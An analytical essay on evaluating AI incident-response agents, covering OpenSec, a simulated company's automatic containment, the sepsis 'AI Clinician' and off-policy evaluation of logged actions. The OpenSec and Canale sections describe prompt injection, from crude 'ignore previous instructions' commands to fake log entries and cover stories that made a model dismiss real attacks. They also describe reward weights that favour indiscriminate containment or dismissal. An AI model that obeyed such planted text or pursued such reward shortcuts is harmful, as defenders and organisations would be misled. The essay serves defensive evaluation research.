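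The newer system's lead over Gemini is larger, at 4.19 actions. If that lead varied between incidents with a standard deviation of 10 actions, the margin of error for 25 incidents would be about 4.1, almost as large as the lead. The result would be more convincing if the lead varied less. Like SIR-Bench's variants of one pattern, the 25 incidents also provide less information than unrelated ones would, because they come from only four datasets.

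The results suggest that a small, specially trained model can write plans for these staged attacks at least as well as much larger general models from 2025. They don't show that it would restore a company's network sooner. Under the same assumption about variation, halving the margin of error would take about 100 independent incidents, each with its own reference plan.

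## Fast containment and wrongful containment: OpenSec and a response simulator

The scoring rule in Hammar and colleagues' earlier tests barely penalised wrongful containment. An organisation that lets software act on its own must weigh such errors against the damage a slow response allows. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated environment that records how soon a language model contains an attack and how often it contains the wrong target. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compares automatic containment with human review in a simulated company. Neither study runs these tests on past incidents, so neither can report a lead time.

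### What happens in an OpenSec episode

Each OpenSec episode is an invented incident that can pass through five stages: the attacker sends a phishing e-mail, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches some data and tries to send it out. The defender has 15 steps, and at each one it can search the logs, read an e-mail or alert, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account or submit its final report. The defender's instructions list every containment tool with example calls, which may encourage it to use those tools.

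A second language model plays the attacker and chooses among the moves that the scenario allows at each stage. Its choices could vary from run to run, so OpenSec can store each one and reuse it when the same combination of scenario, step, attacker state and defender action recurs. A defender that repeats its actions therefore faces the same attack. Defenders that act differently may face different attacks, but each attack responds to the defender's actions, whereas a stored log is no longer a reliable guide after the divergence point.

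Every scenario also contains text that the attacker planted to mislead the defender. Some of it is a crude command to ignore previous instructions, and some imitates a security notice or log entry. The defender can't avoid this material, because investigating an attack means reading the attacker's e-mails and traces. OpenSec records a violation if the defender later enters into a tool a name or other detail that appeared only in the planted text. As written, this rule would also penalise a defender for searching the logs to check a planted claim, which is what a careful analyst would do.

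A program scores the episode by comparing the defender's actions with the scenario's list of correct targets, so no language model has to judge the answer. A defender whose report recommends isolating a laptop gets no containment credit unless it also called the tool with the right laptop. This avoids SIR-Bench's problem of matching findings by their wording.

### Five measures of speed and error

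The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the defender contained anything. OpenSec's false positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one wrongful containment, whereas the term usually means the share of harmless cases that cause an alarm. Under OpenSec's definition, blocking one harmless domain during an otherwise perfect response counts as much as isolating three wrong machines.

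Time to first containment counts steps, so a model that takes two minutes per step scores the same as one that takes two seconds. The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions taken after the defender retrieved trusted evidence about the target. Blast radius is the average number of wrongful containments per episode in the 3 February 2026 version of the paper, but the number of wrongful containments for each correct one in results published later that month.

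Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, so a containment rate of 100% is not a fault in itself. For the same reason, OpenSec can't measure how often a model would isolate something when there is no attack.

### Results for eight models

The later results cover eight models, with 40 episodes each:

| Model | Contained something | Contained wrongly | Average first containment (step) | Actions after trusted evidence | Wrongful per correct action |
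|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 72.2% | 0.39 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 62.6% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 0.44 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 4.3 | 35.2% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 | 26.7% | 0.69 |

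GPT-5.2 contained something in all 40 episodes and made at least one wrongful containment in 33 of them. Sonnet 4.5 made at least one in 18. If the episodes are independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 68% to 91% for GPT-5.2 and 31% to 60% for Sonnet 4.5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-5.2 acted more than six steps earlier. In one published example, it began containment while the attacker was still using the stolen password, whereas Sonnet 4.5 began only after the attacker had reached the data.

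Sonnet 4.5's error rate is lower largely because it contained nothing in 15 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage in all 15. It made a wrongful containment in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted, or 72%, which is much closer to GPT-5.2's 82.5%. The two models also made almost the same number of wrongful containments for each correct one.

The average of 10.6 steps to first containment presumably covers only 25 episodes, because the other 15 had no containment. Counting each of those 15 as step 15, the end of the episode, would raise the average to about 12.3.

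Results from the eight models only weakly support Barnes's suggestion that waiting longer leads to fewer wrongful containments. GPT-5.2 Codex acted almost as early as GPT-5.2 but was wrong in far fewer episodes. Opus 4.6 waited nearly twice as long as GPT-5.2 but was wrong in more episodes.

Looking at evidence first did not prevent errors either. The online leaderboard *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026) ranks models by their evidence-gated action rate and uses the false positive rate only to break ties. Sonnet 4.6 therefore ranks first, even though it wrongly contained something in 37 of 40 episodes. A machine's appearance in a log does not necessarily mean that an attacker controls it, so retrieving the log is a sensible precaution but does not prove that the decision was good.

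These numbers are less certain than they look in the table. In the 3 February version, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97% of episodes and Sonnet 4.5 in 72%, compared with 82.5% and 45% in the later version. Chance alone is unlikely to explain Sonnet 4.5's drop, so the scenarios or settings probably changed. The later test set has only 20 scenarios at the difficulty level used, which suggests that each model was tested on every scenario twice. If so, the confidence intervals above are probably too narrow.

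The models also ran under unequal conditions. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index*, Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering by default, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. All answers were limited to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and models might do better with more tokens for reasoning. All these results date from February 2026 and cover no later models.

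Planted text worked best when it looked like ordinary evidence. Crude commands caused violations in at most 7.5% of episodes, while fake notices and log entries did so in up to 45%. Canale found a similar pattern with a language model that decides whether to dismiss alerts. An attacking model repeatedly added text to fields that an intruder could control, with only the dismissal decision as feedback. Within eight attempts, it got Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, a small Google model, to dismiss 56% of 27 attacks that Gemini had not dismissed before. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a maintenance job with a ticket number. In OpenSec, a false story can cause the opposite error, making a defender isolate a harmless machine.

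### How the weights reward indiscriminate action

OpenSec also combines speed and errors into one reward. A defender gets 1 point for each correct containment and loses 0.5 for each wrongful one. It gains a point for each fact about the attack that it reports correctly and loses 0.5 for each it leaves unknown. It loses 2 points for a violation involving planted text and 0.1 for every step.

The containment weights imply how sure a defender should be before it acts. If *p* is the probability that a target belongs to the attack, containing it earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. A defender that maximizes its reward would therefore isolate some machines that are probably harmless. If the penalty for an error were 5 points, *p* would have to be above five sixths.

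OpenSec also limits the total penalty to 1 point for each type of containment action, so wrongful isolations after the second add no penalty. If an incident has three correct targets (a machine, an account and a domain), a defender that isolates every machine, resets every account and blocks every domain earns 3 points and loses at most 3, so it scores no worse on containment than a defender that never acts.

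The results of 3 February show the effect. The last column recalculates each reward with a penalty of 5 points per wrongful containment and no limit:

| Model | Episodes with wrongful containment | Wrongful containments per episode | Reward | Reward with costlier errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 1.23 | 3.46 | −2.08 |
| Gemini 3 | 97% | 1.40 | 3.35 | −2.95 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 90% | 1.18 | 2.99 | −2.32 |
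| Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 1.15 | 2.76 | −2.42 |

The two models that erred in the most episodes earned the highest rewards, while Sonnet 4.5, which erred in the fewest, earned the lowest. Sonnet 4.5 lost points partly because it investigated for longer. It submitted its report about 2.6 steps later than GPT-5.2, which accounts for 0.26 of the 0.70-point gap between them. In the revised results, DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest reward of these four models, and Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest.

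With a larger penalty for each wrongful containment, every reward becomes negative and Gemini 3 falls from second place to last. GPT-5.2 stays first because it made only slightly more wrongful containments per episode than Sonnet 4.5. The penalty would have to exceed 9 points per error before Sonnet 4.5 overtook it. Raising the penalty does not reliably favour the model with the lower false positive rate, because the penalty applies to every wrongful containment, while the rate is the share of episodes with at least one.

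Barnes acknowledges that a high reward can hide operational failure and that the reward alone is not enough to decide whether to deploy a model. The reward's weights matter even more if developers train a model on it. A small model trained on this reward contained only 47.5% of the correct targets and made a wrongful containment in 70% of episodes.

Canale found the same problem in reverse, with models dismissing real attacks. During training, a model earned 1 point for dismissing a false alarm and nothing for sending it to a human. For a real attack, it lost 1 point for dismissing the alert and gained 0.5 for sending it on. If *p* is the probability of an attack, dismissing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending the alert on earns 0.5*p*, so dismissing has the higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4. After each of six training runs with such rewards, the model dismissed 43% to 86%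 of attacks of unfamiliar types, up from 36%. Canale treats the incentive as only a possible explanation, because a fivefold penalty for dismissing an attack reduced the errors in one run but not in another.

### A simulated choice between people and software

Canale's simulated company has 200 employees, 343 managed devices and about 415,000 logged events a day. Its design follows Google's public descriptions of its own infrastructure. The program that generates the events also injects attacks and harmless activity that resembles them, so the correct answer is always known.

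The response test uses a simulated period with 73 attacks. Detection software raised alerts on 39 of them, and no response policy could contain the other 34. A language model then judged each alert. The simulator compared three ways of using these alerts:

- A human reviews every alert, after a delay drawn from a distribution based on working hours.
- Software isolates the target at once if the model calls the alert malicious with at least 80% confidence. It closes the alert if the model calls it harmless, and a human reviews the rest.
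- A stricter version requires at least 95% confidence before it isolates anything.

Human review contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes and required 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment contained only 17, but in a median of 8.9 minutes and with only 6 reviews a day. It took 16 containment actions a day, 2 of them against harmless activity. In one example of such an error, it cut off an engineer who was dealing with an incident, which could prolong the incident.

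Most of the 8.9 minutes probably passed before the model received an alert, because the models in the study took only about 1 to 6 seconds to assess one. A faster model would barely change the result. Earlier alerts would help both the human and the software.

The stricter version took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them wrongful. Its daily rate of wrongful actions was about a third lower than the first version's, but the scored period lasted only a day and a half, so the difference was a single error. Over that period, 3 of the first version's 24 actions were wrongful, compared with 2 of the stricter version's 21.

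A stated confidence of 95% also may not mean much. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Canale's two Gemini models scored 0.25, the same as always saying 50%, and 0.18.

The share of wrongful actions, one in eight, also depends on the simulation's attack rate, about 49 a day for a company of 200 people. Canale warns that the simulated worlds contain far more attacks than a real company would face. With one attack a day and the same harmless activity, software that contained the same proportion of attacks would stop about 0.23 attacks and make 2 wrongful containments a day, or nearly nine errors for each attack stopped.

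### Why 8.9 minutes and 28.7 minutes are not comparable

The two medians describe different sets of attacks: the 17 that the software contained and the 32 that the human contained. A policy that contains only the easiest attacks can have a short median without being faster on any of them.

Suppose a human contains five attacks after 5, 10, 30, 60 and 90 minutes, for a median of 30. Software contains only the first two, after 6 and 11 minutes. Its median is 8.5 minutes, although it is slower than the human on both.

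Something similar could have happened in Canale's test. Half of the 32 attacks that the human contained took no more than 28.7 minutes to contain, and most of the software's 17 may have been among them. The software is probably still faster on the attacks that both policies contained, since it doesn't wait for a reviewer, but we can't tell from the medians by how much.

When the misses are included, the human's median containment time over the 39 attacks with alerts is somewhat above 28.7 minutes, because the human contained more than half of them. The software contained fewer than half, so its median result is that the attack was never contained.

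A paired comparison would list each policy's result for every attack. If all the contained attacks were among the 39 with alerts, both policies must have contained between 10 and 17 of the same attacks. For each of those, the tester would subtract one policy's time from the other's, then take the median of the differences. Attacks that only one policy contained and attacks that neither contained need separate counts. The tester should also run both policies on the same harmless activity, and repeat the human simulation many times because its random delays could put an attack at the start of a shift or in the middle of the night.

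Canale's automatic policy both isolates targets and closes alerts, two powers that an organisation could grant separately. The closures probably cause many of the missed attacks. In a separate test of alert triage on the same attacks, two Gemini models left 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks without any open alert. An organisation could let software isolate a target immediately and still have a human review every alert that the model classifies as harmless. This would keep the fast containments and catch some of the missed attacks, but require more reviews. The published simulation doesn't include this policy.

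Canale tested limits on what a model may close. Alerts above a certain risk went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. With these limits and better detection, Gemini 4 did not close all the alerts for any of the 127 attacks detected in three simulated worlds, but it did so for four attacks in three new worlds. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and an error would do little harm.

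### Putting delay, misses and errors in one formula

*Intrusion Detection Using Cost-Sensitive Classification* (2008) argues for choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost instead of the one most likely to be correct. A tester can apply the same idea to a whole policy:

*C* = *aT* + *mM* + *wW*

Here *T* is the total delay in minutes over the attacks that the policy contained, *M* is the number of attacks it missed and *W* is the number of wrongful containments. A minute of delay costs *a*, a missed attack costs *m* and a wrongful containment costs *w*. The policy with the lower total *C* is better for an organisation with those costs.

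Canale reports medians, not totals, so this example uses the median multiplied by the number of contained attacks as a rough estimate of *T*. This gives 918 minutes for the human and 151 for the software. The human missed 41 of the 73 attacks and the software missed 56. The software made 3 wrongful containments over the day and a half. Canale gives no such figure for the human, so the example uses zero. This favors the human, because most of the e-mails that unaided analysts called malicious in Bono's phishing trial were harmless.

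Let a minute of delay cost 1 unit and a wrongful containment 20:

| Cost of a missed attack | Human review | Automatic containment | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2,558 | 2,451 | Automatic |
| 480 | 20,598 | 27,091 | Human |

The first penalty for a missed attack could suit ransomware that does all its damage within 40 minutes, so missing it is no worse than containing it 40 minutes late. The second could suit an intruder who copies data quietly, where missing the attack is as bad as containing it eight hours late. The ranking changes when the penalty for a missed attack is about 47 units. It also changes if that penalty stays at 40 but the penalty for a wrongful containment rises from 20 to 90, which brings the software's total to 2,661.

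Including analysts' time in the cost would favour the software. The human policy needed about 105 more reviews over the same period, so adding 1 unit per review would double the software's small advantage in the first row. In the second row, each review would have to add about 62 units before the software had the lower cost.

Researchers disagree about whether missing an attack is worse than acting on a false alarm. The 2008 paper assumes that a false alarm does much less harm than an undetected intrusion, and Canale calls dismissing an attack the most expensive error in security. Barnes deliberately does not penalize a missed containment, arguing that isolating the wrong server can stop a working service. Both views are reasonable, because the harm from acting on a false alarm depends on what the software disconnects. A more exact formula would give each machine and account its own value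 of *w*.

Few organisations have those values. *Survivor* (2019), which describes a system for recovering from intrusions, uses levels such as "low" and "high" because monetary costs require accurate asset values and records of earlier intrusions. Levels are easier to agree on and may be enough to choose between two responses to one attack. They aren't enough to choose between Canale's policies, which requires deciding whether 15 more missed attacks are worse than 767 more minutes of delay. For that choice, a tester can publish the counts and the costs at which the ranking changes. An organisation then only has to decide whether a missed attack would cost it more than 47 minutes of delay, which is easier than estimating the exact cost of a missed attack.

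## A sepsis treatment policy scored on hospital records: estimating what untaken actions would have done

OpenSec and Canale's simulator could calculate the effect of each containment because every incident in them was artificial. With records of real incidents, a tester has to estimate what an untaken action would have done from similar cases in which people acted differently. Statisticians call this off-policy evaluation, where a policy is any rule for choosing an action in each situation. In the best-studied attempt, researchers used hospital records to judge a program that recommends drug doses for sepsis, an infection so severe that organs begin to fail.

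### The AI Clinician and its results

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a program that recommends doses of both. They developed it on 17,083 admissions to a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Nobody treated a patient on its advice, so the test resembles a historical replay.

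Komorowski and colleagues divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps. They described the patient at each step by 48 items, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, and a clustering program sorted these descriptions into 750 states. Five dose levels each for fluids and vasopressors, including none, gave 25 possible actions. The researchers counted how often each action in each state led to each other state, then calculated which action would earn the most reward in the long run, with 100 points for a patient who survived and −100 for one who died. The resulting policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave, but it would have kept the test patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

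On the test patients, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose the further doses were above or below them.

The 84.5 is suspiciously high. Without discounting, a policy under which a share *m* of patients die is worth 100 − 200*m* points, so 84.5 points means that just under 8% would die. But the calculation discounts later rewards by 1% per step, which lowers the implied death rate to only about 2% for a stay of 13 steps. Of the test patients, 16.4% actually died in hospital. If the estimate were right, the AI Clinician would have prevented more than half of those deaths. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts at new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis mortality. An effect that large is possible, but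 an error in the estimate is more likely.

The AI Clinician also received some of its evidence too early. The hospital records gave the time when staff took a blood sample, not when the result came back, so the program had some results that the doctors were still waiting for. A security replay has the same flaw if it releases a login record at the time of the login rather than when the record arrived. Komorowski and colleagues also excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, identifying them partly by their deaths soon afterwards, which nobody at the bedside could have known in advance.

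### How to reweight the doctors' records

The logging policy is the policy that produced the records, here the doctors' habits. Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Doctors gave 20 of them a high dose, and 18 survived. They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 60 survived. A new policy would always give the high dose. If the doctors chose at random, the 20 patients are a fair sample of all 100, so each can represent five patients. The estimated survival rate under the new policy is 5 × 18 / 100, or 90%, compared with 78% under the doctors' policy.

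The number five is an importance weight. For an action *a* in a state *s*, let *b*(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the doctors choose it and *e*(*a* | *s*) the probability that the new policy does. The weight is

*w* = *e*(*a* | *s*) / *b*(*a* | *s*)

which is 1/0.2 = 5 for the high dose and 0/0.8 = 0 for the low one. The estimate is the average of weight times outcome over all 100 patients.

Nobody knows the doctors' true probabilities of choosing each treatment, so researchers estimate them from the same records. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, warns that the result depends critically on how precise these estimates are. Komorowski and colleagues checked this by estimating the doctors' policy in 500 different ways. The AI Clinician was better, with no overlap between the two confidence intervals, in only 66.4% of these estimates.

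A patient's survival depends on every dose, so the weight of a whole stay is the product of the weights at each step:

*W* = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ

If the new policy always recommends a dose that doctors give 20% of the time, a patient whose doctors gave it three times in a row counts as 125 patients, and a patient who got a different dose even once counts as zero.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) measured how many patients remain after this weighting. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper. The policy they tested was different from the published one, though it also came from the Boston records and used 750 states. Of the 3,855 patients in the test set, an average of 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients,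 because a short stay gives the doctors and the policy fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

Gottesman and colleagues call the 25 the effective sample size. The term more often means (Σ*W*)² / Σ*W*², which also accounts for unequal weights. If 24 of the 25 patients had a weight of 1 and the last had a weight of 100, this formula would give about 1.5, because the result would depend almost entirely on one patient.

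A few huge weights can also push the average far outside the possible range. Values in this problem must lie between −100 and 100, but some of Gottesman and colleagues' estimates were many orders of magnitude larger. Weighted importance sampling prevents this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. The estimate then always falls within the possible range, even when it comes from very few patients, but it is biased in small samples.

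Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling and softened the AI Clinician's policy so that it chose its preferred action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero, but the change adds very little information. If the other 24 actions share the 1% equally, and a doctor makes a choice that doctors make half the time but the program doesn't recommend, that one step multiplies the patient's weight by about 0.0008.

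### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to use more of the data is to add a model that predicts the outcome of each action. Doubly robust estimation starts with the model's prediction for the action that the new policy would choose. It then corrects this prediction using the model's errors on the actions that doctors took. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

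*q*(*s*, *e*) + *w* × (*R* − *q*(*s*, *a*))

where *R* is the outcome, *q*(*s*, *a*) is the prediction for the action taken and *q*(*s*, *e*) is the prediction for the new policy's choice.

In the example above, suppose the model predicts that 85% of patients survive on the high dose, which would be 17 of the 20 who received it. If 18 actually survived, the correction is 5 × (18 − 17) / 100, or 5 percentage points, and the estimate is again 90%. With enough data, the method gives the right answer if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are correct. But if no patient received the recommended dose, there are no outcomes to correct the model with, and the estimate is just the model's prediction.

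In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, that guess was far too optimistic, since the model's value for the learned policy implied that every patient would survive and leave intensive care early. The doubly robust estimate was also somewhat too optimistic because it used the model. It favoured the learned policy over the doctors, but this apparent advantage disappeared when the model was left out.

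### Why giving no treatment looked best

Gottesman and colleagues also scored a policy of never giving either drug. Under weighted importance sampling, it seemed to outperform all the others, including the doctors' policy. But the estimate used only patients whose doctors had given them neither drug, and these patients were less ill to begin with.

The comparison of mortality with the dose gap has a similar flaw. For their learned policy, Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve as in the AI Clinician paper, with the lowest mortality where doctors had given the recommended dose. But policies that recommended random doses or no treatment produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. Doctors give the highest doses to the sickest patients, who die most often. Any policy that mostly recommends low doses will seem to do well, because the patients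 whose doses were furthest from its recommendations are the sickest.

The learned policy also depended heavily on the random starting points used to sort patients into 100 states. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated the sorting from new starting points, the recommended treatments matched the original ones only 26% of the time. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their policy and kept the one with the best lower confidence limit. Choosing the highest of 500 noisy estimates exaggerates the winner's value, so the separate test hospitals were important. But a bias towards healthier patients would raise the estimate in both sets of hospitals.

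Jeter and colleagues (2019) criticised the published AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that the no-drug policy beat the doctors in most runs, and they were concerned that the program would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) set out the objections and answered them in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

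Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician benefits in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. The higher doses are good evidence that the program has not simply learned to avoid treatment. But the patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommends may still have been healthier.

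Komorowski and colleagues replied that current practice is not a gold standard and that earlier, lower doses of vasopressors may help patients with normal blood pressure. That is a good reason to run a clinical trial, but hospital records can't settle whether such doses help. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so the results were weak evidence about the original program.

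As evidence that their model of patients was accurate, Komorowski and colleagues simulated patients under the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, almost identical to the actual 22.5%. But this tests the model mainly on actions that doctors often took. In almost a third of the 750 states, no more than 5% of patients had received the AI Clinician's preferred action, so there was much less evidence about that action's effects.

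The reply also identified a fault in the dose-gap figure. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less had an average gap of zero, and so counted as having received the recommended treatment. Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as "not yet ready for clinical use" and called for tests on current patients.

### Evaluations after 2019

*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) rejects off-policy evaluation for sepsis because a policy that withheld treatment from critically ill patients could get a very high score. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so the ones who died would have weights close to zero and their deaths would hardly affect the score.

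The AI Clinician also seems hard to transfer to emergency departments. *Beyond Prediction*, a 2025 review, cites a study of its suitability there, which found that fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour and 49% had received no treatment.

In 2026, researchers were still developing new policies on the Boston records. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports how often its policy agrees with clinicians, among other measures, because the researchers could not test it on live patients. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that doctors' habits and hospital practice distort what a program learns from such records. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) suggests running a policy in shadow mode on current patients. Shadow mode would provide newer data and correct timing, but the outcomes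 would still result from the doctors' choices.

### What incident logs lack

Importance weighting is reliable only under two conditions. The first, which statisticians call overlap, is that people sometimes took each action the new policy would choose, in the same situations. The second is that the records contain everything that influenced both the human choice and the outcome. No calculation can confirm the second condition, so someone who knows the work has to judge whether it holds.

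Security teams often break the overlap condition deliberately by following playbooks, written procedures that prescribe a response to each kind of alert. If the playbook requires isolating a laptop whenever EDR finds a password-stealing tool on it, the log contains no case in which a laptop with such a tool stayed connected. A tester therefore can't estimate from the log what a defender less quick to isolate laptops would have achieved.

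Overlap also fails for speed, which is the main argument for autonomous defenders. Isolating a laptop after ten seconds can have a very different outcome from isolating it after 47 minutes, even though both belong to the same action class. If analysts never act within ten seconds, their records contain no direct evidence of what acting that fast would achieve. The sepsis studies avoided this problem by treating all doses within the same four hours as one decision, but four hours would cover most of a fast attack.

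Unrecorded information can be even more misleading. Suppose a detector raises 1,000 identical alerts, and the analysts phone the employee about each one. In 800 cases, the employee explains the activity, the analysts leave the laptop connected and no damage follows. In the other 200, nobody can explain it, so the analysts isolate the laptop, and 150 of these incidents end without damage. The log includes the alerts, actions and outcomes but not the phone calls.

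A policy of never isolating a laptop matches the 800 cases, each with a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Its estimated success rate is 1.25 × 800 / 1,000, or 100%. A policy of always isolating matches the other 200, each with a weight of 5, and its estimated success rate is 5 × 150 / 1,000, or 75%. The estimate favours ignoring every alert, for the same reason that giving no treatment looked best for sepsis. Analysts' knowledge of the business can bias the estimate in the same way, such as when an analyst leaves a server running because it is about to run payroll. Organisations can reduce this problem by having analysts record such reasons when they make the decision.

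An attacker, unlike a disease, may also learn how an organisation responds. If a defender's actions match the log throughout an incident, the log records how that attacker reacted to them. But we can't tell from it how later attackers would behave once they knew that software isolates laptops within seconds. They might move through the network more slowly, or trick the defender into isolating machines that the business needs.

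### Ten decisions at 80% agreement

Even with complete records, long incidents leave little usable data. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 incidents with ten decisions each, and the defender agrees with the analysts on 80% of decisions. If agreement on one decision doesn't affect the next, the chance of agreement on all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%, so about 107 incidents match throughout. The other 893 get a weight of zero from the first disagreement onwards, although the defender agreed with most of the decisions in them.

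The number of complete matches falls quickly as incidents get longer:

| Agreement per decision | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 328 | 107 | 12 |
| 90% | 900 | 590 | 349 | 122 |
| 95% | 950 | 774 | 599 | 358 |

If 90 of the 107 matching incidents ended without serious damage, the estimated success rate would be 84%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With all 1,000 incidents, the margin would be about 2 points.

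In practice, some incidents are easier than others. Suppose the defender agrees with analysts on 95% of decisions in half of the incidents and on 65% in the other half. The average is still 80%, but about 306 incidents now match throughout, 299 easy and 7 difficult. To represent all 1,000 incidents, each easy match has to count as 1.7 incidents and each difficult one as 74. The formula for unequal weights gives an effective sample size of only about 26, so the estimate is much less certain than before, even though almost three times as many incidents match.

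### Logs in which chance made the choice

Websites can avoid many of these problems by making some choices at random. In 2011, Li and colleagues published a method for testing programs that choose news articles. The website shows visitors randomly chosen articles and records their clicks. The tester goes through the log in order and has the new program choose an article for each visitor. If the program picks the article the visitor saw, the tester keeps the visit and lets the program learn from the result. Otherwise the tester discards the visit.

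Because the original articles were chosen at random, the remaining visits are a fair sample of what would have happened with the program in service. If editors had chosen the articles, the sample would contain only visits on which their choice matched the program's, and might no longer be fair. Researchers call this method replay, but unlike a historical replay of an incident, it discards every case in which the program's choice differs from the recorded one.

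If 20 articles are equally likely to be shown, the tester keeps only one visit in 20. A busy website has enough visits for this. *contextual* (van Emden and Kaptein, 2018), which describes software for such tests, compared seven policies on almost 46 million recorded events. No single organisation has anywhere near that many security incidents.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents* (Wei, Bierbrauer and colleagues, 2024), from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, simulates the theft of data from a database on a military network. An insider hides the data in ping messages, which computers normally use to test a connection. While the logs were being collected, the defender chose at random between doing nothing, changing a user's password, shutting down the database server and consulting an operator before changing a password. The logs therefore covered every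 action, and no unrecorded phone call could affect the choice.

Wei and colleagues then calculated a playbook from the logs in minutes. Under this playbook, the defender would change a user's password when that user switches folders, and shut down the database server when someone runs a disk check. Both responses would disrupt ordinary work. The defender could see which commands people ran but not whether they were malicious.

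The researchers tested the playbook by running it in the simulation, so they didn't need importance weights. They measured how many attempted thefts it stopped and how much normal activity it left undisturbed. It mostly did better than the baseline for the first five rounds, but its advantage faded as the attacker adapted while the playbook stayed the same. Choosing the logged actions at random had solved the problems of overlap and unrecorded reasons, but not the problem of a changing opponent. The baseline was also weak. The researchers call it a static playbook in a caption, but they write in the text that it chose actions at random, so the study doesn't show that the learned playbook is better than the ones security teams use.

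An organisation can't respond to serious attacks at random, but it could randomise its response to minor alerts where either option is acceptable, and record the probability of each choice. Changes to a playbook also provide some variation in responses. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) combines logs from several past policies by using each action's average probability across all of them. An action then needs to have been possible under at least one of the old policies, not all of them.

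Combining logs carelessly can make the estimate worse. In a small example, Agarwal and colleagues reduced the variance of a simpler estimate from 64.27 to 4.27 by discarding the data from the policy that least resembled the new one. Using logs from old playbooks adds another risk. The attacks may have changed at the same time as the procedures, so a tester could mistake a change in the attacks for an effect of the playbook.

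### Fixed rules and bounds

A log can be useful even if a fixed rule chose every action. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) compares cases on either side of the rule's boundary. Suppose a playbook isolates every laptop with a risk score of 80 or more. Laptops with scores of 79 and 81 are probably very similar, so the difference in their outcomes is a reasonable estimate of the effect of isolation near 80. This would help a tester judge a defender that lowers the threshold to 78.

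The comparison is much less informative about a laptop with a score of 30. To extend their result to all cases, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference between two actions' effects is the same in every case. That assumption is unlikely to hold in security, because isolating a laptop does more good when an attack is probable. Their method also covers only single decisions, not sequences. The tester must know the rule and be able to run it.

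Even near the boundary, the two groups of laptops may not be comparable. If analysts also phone the owner of every laptop that scores 80 or more, the comparison measures the combined effect of the call and the isolation. An attacker who knows the threshold may also keep the score just below it, which would make the laptops at 79 more dangerous than they look.

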